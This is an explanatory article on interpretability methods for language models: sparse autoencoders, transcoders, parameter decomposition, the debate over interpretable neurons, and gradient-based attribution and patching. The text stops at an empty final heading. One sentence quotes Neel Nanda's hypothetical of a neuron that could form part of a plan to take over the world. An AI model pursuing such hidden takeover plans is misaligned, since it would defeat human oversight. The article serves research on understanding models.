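# Unsupervised methods for finding the features that drive a model's decisions

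## What it means for a feature to drive a decision

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps set by training rather than by a programmer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those steps compute, often by describing the inside of the network in terms of features. A feature is an internal unit, or a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers, that researchers treat as one candidate cause of an output. One feature might respond to mentions of California, another to errors in computer code. A large language model contains far more features than anyone can look at. Unsupervised methods are meant to pick out the few that matter most for a given output, without a person first labelling examples or guessing which features are responsible.

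Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet completes the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". A person would work this out from the Los Angeles Lakers and California. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) asked which of the model's features produced the answer. They had identified about a million features in the model's middle layer. They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how far the model's score for "Sacramento" fell relative to its score for "Albany", the most likely other capital. The five features with the largest effect responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capital cities, Los Angeles and the Lakers.

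An analyst who had only looked at the most active features would have missed most of this. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity across the prompt, the California feature 97th and a Los Angeles area-code feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect, compared with eight of the top ten by attribution, a quick estimate of each feature's effect. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, ranking by attribution mostly turned up features that tracked the input or the coming output, not interesting steps in between. The researchers suspect that the relevant computation in those cases happened in layers they had not studied.

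### Inside a language model

Claude and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it holds a list of numbers, the activation. Much of the analysis concerns the residual stream, a running total that every layer takes as its input and adds to. Each layer adds the output of an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as

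h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 represents the input tokens and the formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Because the total is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much one component, or one feature, contributed to it.

After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. The analyst picks a single number to explain, called the output score. For the Bryant sentence, it was the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany". For each number in an activation, the gradient gives the rate at which the output score would change if that number changed slightly. Attribution uses the gradient to estimate each feature's contribution to the score without running the network separately for each feature.

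To check such an estimate, the analyst has to intervene in the network. Ablation removes a feature, or sets it to a reference value, and measures the change in the output. Steering adds or subtracts the feature's direction during a run to see how the behaviour changes. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge.

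Individual neurons make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore usually learn a dictionary, which is the full set of features for one place in the network. They do this with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds each activation from a few features at a time.

### Active, encoding, causal

A feature can be active on an input, it can encode information about that input, and the model's output can depend on it. A feature can have one of these properties without the others.

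Activity is the easiest to observe and often the least informative. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", and Claude completed it with "sad". The two features with the largest effect on that answer were one for a need to be alone and one for sadness. The feature for a need to be alone was also the most active, once they had excluded several that always fire at the start of a text. But the next two most active features were for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". Those two track the wording and do little to explain why Claude wrote "sad".

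To find out whether an activation encodes a concept, researchers usually train a linear probe. They collect inputs with and without the concept, label them, and fit a simple classifier to the network's activations. For an activation h, the probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where training sets the weights W and the offset b, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe predicts the label well on new inputs, a linear readout can recover the concept from the activation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) names a 2017 paper by Alain and Bengio as an influential early example.

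Probe accuracy can mislead even about whether a network encodes a feature. A probe may score well because it has memorised which words carry which label, a problem that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. To guard against this, researchers use control tasks, in which they assign random labels to words, train a second probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. If the difference is small, the original accuracy was weak evidence that the network encodes the feature.

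Even if the probe passes, the network may not use the information the probe found. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers can ignore information left behind by earlier processing. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes on the speech model wav2vec2-base recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sounds with 70.3%. These accuracies show that both kinds of information are available, but not how much either one shapes the representation, let alone the output. The higher accuracy for speaker identity therefore doesn't establish that the representation is mostly about who is talking.

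Dependence is a claim about what would happen if the feature were different, so the direct way to test it is to change the feature. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues turned the linear probe into such a test, which they called amnesic probing. For a property with two values, the probe supplies a direction w, and the researcher removes that direction from the activation:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The network then continues from h̃. If it gets worse at its task, it was using something along w. Barez and colleagues warn against taking an unchanged output as proof that the information went unused, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same output by another route. The removal can also leave some of the information in place or damage neighbouring concepts.

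Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude that fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not on typing errors in English prose. This was good evidence that the feature responds to errors in code, but not that it affects what the model writes. To test whether it does, they intervened by forcing the feature to a high value on code without a bug, and the model produced an error message for an error that did not exist. When they forced it to a large negative value on buggy code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. A successful steering experiment shows that a feature influences the output, but it does not reveal the mechanism, because steering can disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the network does not normally use.

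Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an intervention on an intermediate step. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a later Claude model answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This change would be unexpected if the model had simply memorised the question with its answer.

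The features that track an answer most closely are not always the ones that drive it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example. Google's Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that looks for associations between features and outputs picked 39 features for the task. Ablating the feature it ranked first barely changed the probability, even though this altered the activation four times as much as ablating the 23rd. Ablating the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the answer, which counts as driving the output just as much as promoting the answer does. Guo and colleagues chose the example after the fact to illustrate the gap, but their wider tests on four pairs of model and dictionary support the same conclusion.

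They also explain why observation alone cannot show whether a feature drives a decision. Two functions can give identical outputs for every activation that the test prompts produce, yet have different slopes in a direction along which those activations never vary. Any statistic computed from the observed activations and outputs, such as a correlation or a probe's weights, will then be the same for both functions, even though moving the activation in that direction will affect their outputs differently. In their data, nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. Small groups of prompts (eleven at most) make this more likely, but analysts commonly work with small groups. Distinguishing the two functions requires using the network itself, either to compute gradients or to run the intervention.

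Whether a feature drives a decision also depends on the question. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the biggest rival of the team Kobe Bryant played for, the Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, while the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

### What "unsupervised" covers

A method can be unsupervised at two stages. It can learn its features without labels, by looking for recurring structure in a large collection of activations. It can also rank features without the analyst naming a suspected cause, by scoring every active feature against the output. A linear probe is unsupervised at neither stage, because someone has to choose the concept first and supply labelled examples of it.

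For a concept that somebody has already chosen, a probe often works better than a sparse autoencoder. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review two large comparisons. In one, which used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers built on an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. In the other, which used 500 concepts, four simple baselines beat the autoencoder. Peng and colleagues plausibly suggest that the classifier gets less information because the autoencoder only approximates the activation.

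Their main argument is that these comparisons test the wrong thing for anyone looking for causes. A detection task gives the method a concept to look for, but a researcher searching for causes needs the method to find the concept. Even a familiar concept may have to be found this way, because a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing beforehand that it predicts clicks on a headline. A probe for surprise would confirm the connection, but only if the researcher had thought to build one.

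Many working systems mix labelled and unlabelled steps. Templeton and colleagues learned their dictionary without labels, then found a feature for unsafe code by fitting a linear classifier to a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. The headline research that Peng and colleagues discuss also learns features from text alone, then selects those that predict a measured outcome. Even the Bryant ranking, which left the cause open, required the analyst to choose the effect to explain, in this case the contrast between "Sacramento" and "Albany". With other contrasts, the ranking sometimes brought up features broadly related to trivia questions or geography.

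### Why the selection has to be automatic

The first reason is the number of active features. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries for the same layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token. At nearly 300 per token, an analyst would have over three thousand combinations of feature and position to check for a twelve-token prompt, in just one layer. Even after a selection has reduced that number, Anthropic estimated that interpreting the remaining features takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words.

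The second reason is that people guess wrong about causes. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude writes the second line of a rhyming couplet and expected to show that it picks the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. But they found features for the rhyming word "rabbit" already active before the line began. When they suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. An analyst who looked for features only at the end of the line could easily have missed this.

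Asking the model which features might have driven its decision does not help much. Claude adds 36 and 59 through parallel paths, one that approximates the total and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. An analyst who relied on that explanation would look for a carrying step instead of these paths.

Automatic selection can only rank the features that a dictionary contains, so it misses any that the dictionary lacks. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it captures may be an artefact of the tools.

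The work therefore runs in a fixed order, and anything missed in an early step is also missing from the later ones. Researchers first learn a dictionary of candidate features, then score each feature's effect on a chosen output. These scores are only estimates, so they test the highest-scoring features by ablation or steering. A ranked list does not show how one feature affects another, so they trace the connections between features and group the patterns that recur across many decisions. Finally, they name the features and display them to an analyst, who could do little with the fact that feature 81163 pushed the model towards "Sacramento" without knowing that it is the California feature.

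## Learning candidate features without labels

Researchers learn dictionaries because they long believed that a network's own units were too hard to interpret. The natural unit to start with is the neuron, a hidden unit inside an MLP. The best-known example of a neuron that is hard to interpret comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, where a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Even if an analyst found that this neuron had driven a classification, they wouldn't know whether the network had detected a cat or a car. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

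### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. On this account, a network with more concepts to represent than neurons assigns each concept a direction across several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 essay for lay readers, illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. One way to do this is to space five directions evenly around a circle. With the activities of the two neurons as coordinates, concept A lies at (1, 0), B at (0.31, 0.95), C at (−0.81, 0.59), D at (−0.81, −0.59) and E at (0.31, −0.95). The first neuron is positive for A, B and E, and the second for B and C, so neither stands for a single concept.

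The network can still detect which concept is present by measuring how far the activation points along each direction. If only A is present, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and keeping only positive results leaves just A. But if A and C are present together, the readings become 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and the same rule leaves only B, which is absent. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts occur at the same time. Language mostly meets this condition, since any one sentence involves very few of the concepts a model represents.

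If the superposition hypothesis is right, ranking neurons ranks mixtures of features, and the analyst needs the directions in activation space that correspond to the individual features. These directions aren't known in advance, so a sparse autoencoder is trained to find them under the assumption that only a few are active at once.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers run the network over a large collection of text and save its activation at one layer for each token. They then use these activations to train an autoencoder to turn each activation x into a list of feature activities f and rebuild x from that list.

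The first half of the autoencoder is the encoder. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, it computes

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc).

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and each row is used to score how well the activation matches that feature. Training also sets the two offsets, b_pre and b_enc. The sparsity rule g sets most of the scores to zero. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. In the early experiment that the 2023 essay describes, the network had 512 neurons and the dictionaries had about 2,000 to 100,000 features.

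The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre.

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, the same direction that researchers add or subtract when they steer. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without some limit on the number of active features, the autoencoder could reconstruct x almost perfectly by combining hundreds of them, and there would be little reason for any one feature to match a concept.

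There are three common ways to impose the limit. The oldest uses an L1 penalty, where S(f) is the sum of the feature activities, with a ReLU for g, which replaces negative scores with zero. Researchers also fix or penalise the length of the decoder columns, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the columns. Even then, L1 shrinks features that should be active. Suppose one feature of unit length is present with true strength s. Training then minimises (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. If s = 2 and λ = 0.4, the learned activity is 1.8 instead of 2.

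A TopK autoencoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty and causes no shrinkage of this kind. But it allows as many features for a comma as for an informative word. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, leaving scores above it unchanged and setting scores below it to zero. Here S(f) counts the active features. This count doesn't respond to small changes in the weights, so researchers train the autoencoder with an approximate gradient near the threshold.

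To see how the rules differ in the five-concept example, suppose the network produces the activation (2, 0.3), which is concept A at strength 2 plus a small remainder. Let the encoder rows and decoder columns both be the five directions above, and let b_pre be zero. The scores for A to E are then 2.00, 0.90, −1.44, −1.79 and 0.33.

| Rule | Active features | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
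| ReLU, no offset | A 2.00, B 0.90, E 0.33 | (2.38, 0.54) | 0.20 |
| ReLU, offset of −1 | A 1.00 | (1, 0) | 1.09 |
| TopK with k = 1 | A 2.00 | (2, 0) | 0.09 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | A 2.00 | (2, 0) | 0.09 |

ReLU without an offset activates two concepts that are absent. Adding the offset removes them but also halves the activity of A. Training could partly correct this loss by scaling up the encoder, which is held fixed in this example. TopK and JumpReLU recover A at full strength. Both leave the remainder (0, 0.3) unexplained, which could be noise or a sixth concept missing from the dictionary.

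### Transcoders

An autoencoder trained on an MLP's output may show that the output contains an "Austin" feature, but not what in the MLP's input produced that feature. Because the MLP is nonlinear, an input feature's influence on an output feature varies from prompt to prompt.

A transcoder imitates the computation. It takes the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output m:

m̂ = W_dec g(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec, with loss L = ‖m − m̂‖² + λ S(f).

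The formula is nearly the same as before, apart from the target, but each feature now reads from one direction and writes to another. This makes connections between features easy to calculate. Suppose a feature in one layer writes (0.5, 1) into the residual stream and a feature in a later layer reads along (2, 1). Each unit of activity in the first feature adds 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 to the score of the second. If we ignore attention and rescaling, this number is the same for every prompt.

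A transcoder can closely match an MLP's output without computing it the same way. For example, an MLP might calculate sums while its transcoder stores the answers to common sums as separate features. Both would give the right output on common sums, but an analyst who looked only at the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the answers.

A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature write to its own layer's MLP output and to those of all later layers. If f_k holds the features that read from layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

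m̂_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) f_k, summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ, plus an offset.

Suppose a model first represents "Texas" at layer 5 and keeps strengthening it up to layer 10. Ordinary transcoders would need a Texas feature at each of the six layers, and a ranking could list all six. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature with six sets of output weights, but it is larger overall. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) tried the approach on GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers. A full cross-layer transcoder for twelve layers has 78 decoder matrices, while a set of ordinary transcoders has 12. A cross-layer transcoder may also skip real steps. If layer 8 depends on work that layer 7 did, a feature from layer 5 might still learn to predict layer 8's output directly, which would hide the step at layer 7.

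Neither kind of transcoder replaces the attention modules, so a ranking of transcoder features says little about why information moved from one token to another. (Crosscoders, a related tool, learn a shared dictionary for several layers or several models.)

### What the dictionary leaves out

All of these tools leave some reconstruction error. For an autoencoder, the true activation is x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the reconstruction from the features and ε is the error. The network's later layers use all of x, so ε can contain causes of the output that ranking the features will not reveal.

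A small reconstruction error can have a large effect on the output. In the example above, the remainder (0, 0.3) makes up about 2% of the activation's squared length. Suppose the gradient of the output score is (0.1, 2). Feature A then contributes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the score, while the remainder contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, three times as much. The autoencoder's loss doesn't account for this difference because it measures only distance in activation space, not how the network uses the activation.

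The errors in practice are larger than in this example. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was unexplained. Some concepts were missing entirely. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the dictionary with 34 million features. When Marks, Rager and colleagues traced circuits made of autoencoder features, they allowed the error to be a node in the circuit. This shows when the error matters, but not what it contains.

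A larger dictionary usually lowers the error but worsens feature splitting, in which one feature is divided into several finer ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The finer features can be useful, but they complicate a ranking. If San Francisco contributes 0.9 to an output score and three features share that contribution equally, each gets 0.3. All three then rank below an unrelated feature that contributes 0.4, although San Francisco matters more than twice as much. The analyst can add the three scores, but only after recognising that all three features concern San Francisco.

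Absorption, which is harder to notice, happens when one concept implies another, as "Texas" implies "US state". Ideally, the autoencoder would activate both features on the word "Texas". Suppose their directions are at right angles, have length one and each contribute with strength 1. The L1 penalty is then proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. The autoencoder can lower this penalty by pointing its Texas feature along the sum of the two directions and leaving the state feature off. The sum has length √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41 and the reconstruction is just as good. A penalty on the number of active features also favors this solution, since the number falls from two to one.

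The resulting feature seems to mean "US state" and fires for Ohio and Nevada, but not for Texas. The Texas feature contains the information that Texas is a state, though its label probably won't mention this. An analyst who checked the state feature on a prompt about Texas would find zero activity and might mistakenly conclude that the model didn't use that information. Steering with the Texas feature would also add the state direction, making it harder to tell whether the effect came from the state direction or from what is specific to Texas.

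Retraining an autoencoder can also change which candidate features it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, varying only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for an MLP in Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. TopK autoencoders were less stable than those with an L1 penalty, so TopK, which avoids shrinkage, may make the learned features less repeatable.

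A feature found in only one training run can still be a real direction that affects the output. But if a second run divides the same activations differently, it's hard to claim that the feature is *the* unit the network uses. The feature an analyst ranks highest may have no counterpart in the second dictionary. A finding that holds in both dictionaries deserves more trust, though checking this requires training twice.

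### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights rather than its activations. Part of the motivation is that a list of features omits how those features are arranged. Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview with Lee Sharkey of the AI company Goodfire, gives the days of the week as an example. Some networks place the seven days in a plane, where a rotation turns each day into the next. A dictionary with seven separate day features would identify the day but not represent the rotation.

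The method writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ, summed over components c.

Each component reads the activation along v_c and writes the result along u_c. If an activation has nothing along v_c, that component can be removed without effect. Training looks for components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2025, a small additional network estimates which components matter for the input, and training then weakens or removes the others at random. If the output changes, the loss goes up. Training therefore includes a form of ablation, which an ordinary autoencoder's training lacks.

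The components must add up to the original weights, so in principle the method leaves no remainder, whereas an autoencoder can miss causes that fall in its remainder. The method has been slower to reach large models because it must optimise over a copy of the network's weights and run many ablated versions of the network. Goodfire lists a newer paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from May 2026.

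### The return to neurons

The other alternative, using the model's own neurons, needs no extra training. Arora and colleagues argue for it partly because neurons have no reconstruction error and learned features suffer from splitting and absorption. To explain subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they needed about as few neurons as autoencoder features. They also identify a flaw in earlier comparisons, which used the MLP's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. There is more reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful before this mixing, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Using the activations from before the mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

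Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, had helped to popularise the idea of polysemantic neurons. He now thinks that the cat and car neuron detects a V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that fox faces and flames that form a V also excite the neuron, while rounded shapes inhibit it. Cammarata blames architectural problems and weak tools for the confusion in InceptionV1's last layer, where he and others had once found almost no interpretable neurons. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in model size or training data, he puts the share of interpretable neurons at 99 to 100%.

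He calls what remains recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. When a neuron's meanings are related like this, an analyst can use its past behaviour to help predict how it will respond to a new input, whereas past behaviour is of very little help if the network combined the meanings arbitrarily, as in superposition.

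According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, and judged that about 70% have just one main meaning. In 2023, he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The 70% figure has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, but there is more uncertainty about what counts as one main meaning.

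The 1.7% and 70% figures come from different tests. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron and then scored the explanations. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The 1.7% figure would mean about 5,200 neurons, so it presumably uses a lower threshold. OpenAI also noted that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, so some of the low scores must be due to GPT-4 rather than the neurons. The 70% figure comes from a researcher who used much better AI tools and asked a looser question.

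Cammarata reports an even higher share for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. In a preliminary audit, he estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the input. Their output can be positive or negative, and each sign can have a different job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the research is solid, but in *I Can See Everything* he warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement, because the models, units and standards all differ.

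Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but never be able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

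Nanda's first objection seems right about at least the most famous example. Relabelling the cat and car neuron as a V-shape neuron makes it coherent, but an analyst who learns that it drove a classification still needs to know which other neurons were active to tell whether the picture showed a cat or a car. It's also easy to find a common theme after looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most, so a better test is whether the description predicts how the neuron responds to new ones.

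*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), takes up this test. Among other checks, it evaluates whether descriptions of neurons can be used to detect and simulate their activity, and it includes random directions as a baseline. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. The paper makes the claim more carefully, but it isn't independent confirmation because Cammarata is a co-author.

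In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who are not from Goodfire, study what a neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to mix software and scripture when judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

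Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A ranking of neurons may therefore divide one cause among many small entries, much as feature splitting does.

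## Scoring features by their effect on the output

Once researchers have a set of candidate features, whether neurons or features from a learned dictionary, they have to rank them by their effect on an output score. The same features can rank quite differently depending on which score is used.

### Choosing the output score

The simplest output score is a single logit, such as the logit of "Sacramento". Researchers who want to know why a model preferred one answer to another use the difference between the two answers' logits. The table below gives invented numbers for three features that might be active when a model completes the sentence about Kobe Bryant. Each entry is the amount the feature adds to the score.

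| Feature | "Sacramento" logit | "Albany" logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| California | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| New York | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |

The capital-cities feature has the largest effect on the "Sacramento" logit. But it raises both cities' logits by nearly the same amount, so it has the smallest effect on the difference between them. When features are ranked by this difference, the New York feature moves up to second place because it shifts the difference towards Albany. The single logit helps explain why the model named Sacramento at all, while the difference explains why it named Sacramento rather than Albany. Ranking by a single logit can also mislead, because a feature that raised every token's logit by 2 would rank highly without changing any token's probability.

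*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a paper on experiments that alter a network's activations, describes the logit difference as standard. *AtP* (2024) lists other common metrics, including the model's prediction loss and the probability of the correct next token.

Scoring features by the gradient of the output probability understates their effect when a model is confident. For this reason, Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used the logit as the output score for a model they trained to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days. If a two-way classifier gives a probability p, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so every feature would seem to have almost no effect on the model's most confident predictions. The order of the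 features within one note wouldn't change, but averages across notes would give those predictions almost no weight.

Some networks have no labelled output to explain. An encoder might turn images into lists of numbers for clustering, where no single number has a known meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, get around this by measuring similarity to the network's own representation. If r(x) is the representation of the original input x, the output score for an altered input x̃ is

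s(x̃) = r(x) · r(x̃),

where r(x) stays fixed. Suppose an image has the representation (3, 1), so that its score is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. If covering one patch of the image changes the representation to (1, 1), the score falls to 4 and the patch gets an importance of 6. If covering another patch changes it to (3, 0), the score falls to 9 and that patch gets an importance of 1. Strongly active units get the most weight, and units with a value of zero get none.

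Changes at right angles to the original representation don't affect this score. If covering a third patch produced (2, 4), the score would still be 10, although the representation had moved further than in either of the other cases. Explaining a single unit of the representation instead doesn't easily solve this problem. Crabbé and van der Schaar tried this on autoencoders designed to give each unit a separate meaning, and better separation between the units didn't seem to make the results easier to interpret.

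The method was developed for parts of the input, but the score is a single number with a gradient, so the method would also work for features in an earlier layer. It would identify the features that shaped the representation, which may not be the ones that drive a later decision based on that representation.

### From a gradient to an attribution

Gradient-based scores come from image recognition. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of a classifier's class score with respect to each pixel and displayed the result as an image, called a saliency map. Researchers later produced similar maps for words. Mu and Chen point out that such a map shows where the important text is but not which concept the model derived from it. If a map highlights the word "stable" in a discharge note, the model may be responding to the patient's condition or only to a hospital's template.

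Scoring internal features in the same way requires one more step. Let x_t be the network's activation at token position t, f_tj the activity of feature j at that position, and d_j the feature's decoder direction. Ablating the feature subtracts f_tj d_j from the activation. Let F be the output score and g_t its gradient with respect to x_t. A small change Δ in x_t changes the score by about g_t · Δ. Substituting Δ = −f_tj d_j and adding up the positions gives an estimated change of −Σ f_tj (d_j · g_t). Researchers reverse the sign, so that a feature whose removal would lower the score gets a positive attribution:

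A_j = Σ f_tj (d_j · g_t), summed over positions t.

The activity f_tj measures how much of the feature is present, and the gradient product d_j · g_t measures how sensitive the score is to it. A feature needs both to get a large attribution. Here is an example with three features, each active at a single position:

| Feature | Activity | Gradient product | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
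| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

Feature A is by far the most active but has the smallest effect, while feature B is the least active and has the largest. Feature C has a negative effect, so removing it would raise the score by about 1.2. Mu and Chen ignore the sign of the effect when measuring a feature's overall importance, which here gives the order B, C, A. They keep the sign when presenting the evidence for and against a particular prediction.

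Adding up a feature's attributions across positions can hide its effect. If a feature raises the score by 1 at one word and lowers it by 1 at another, its total attribution is zero even though it matters at both. An analyst can avoid this by ranking each combination of feature and position separately, though this makes the list longer.

A feature's attribution also depends on the reference value. The formula compares each feature with its absence, but an analyst can compare it with its average activity by replacing f_tj with f_tj minus the average. If the averages for A, B and C are 7.5, 0 and 3, the attributions become 0.025, 1.8 and 0.6. Feature C's attribution is now positive because C is less active than usual on this input, which raises the output. Neither version is the true effect of feature C, so Guo and colleagues define attribution only relative to a stated intervention.

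### Attribution patching and its cost

Ablating a feature and running the network again measures the feature's effect on the output exactly. Mu and Chen's main dictionaries have 8,192 features, so scoring all of them this way would take 8,192 extra runs per note. Attribution approximates these scores with one forward pass, one backward pass to compute the gradients, and a matrix multiplication that scores every feature at once. Using attribution, Mu and Chen processed their entire test set in about six minutes on one GPU. On 30 notes, the attribution rankings closely matched those from ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

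Researchers often want to compare a feature with its value on a different prompt, not with its absence. In activation patching, they run the network on two contrasting prompts, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure the change in the output score. To study the Bryant example, they might use a second prompt about a player from a New York team and look for the components that shift the answer from "Sacramento" to "Albany". If a is the component's original activation and a′ is its activation on the other prompt, the exact effect is

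F(a′) − F(a),

where the rest of the input stays the same. Attribution patching, a name that *AtP* credits to Neel Nanda, replaces this with the estimate

g · (a′ − a),

where g is the gradient of the score at a. The attribution formula for features is a special case. There, a′ is the original activation without the feature, and the sign is reversed.

| Method | Passes through the network for one prompt and N features |
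|---|---|
| Exact ablation | N + 1 forward |
| Attribution by the formula above | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Activation patching | N + 2 forward |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |

For 100 prompts and 3,000 features, activation patching takes about 300,000 passes and attribution patching takes 300. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the compute for activation patching as growing with the number of prompts times the number of components, and the compute for attribution patching as growing only with the number of prompts. AtP* mentions models with billions of components or more, for which activation patching, the exact method, is infeasible.

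### When the estimate is wrong

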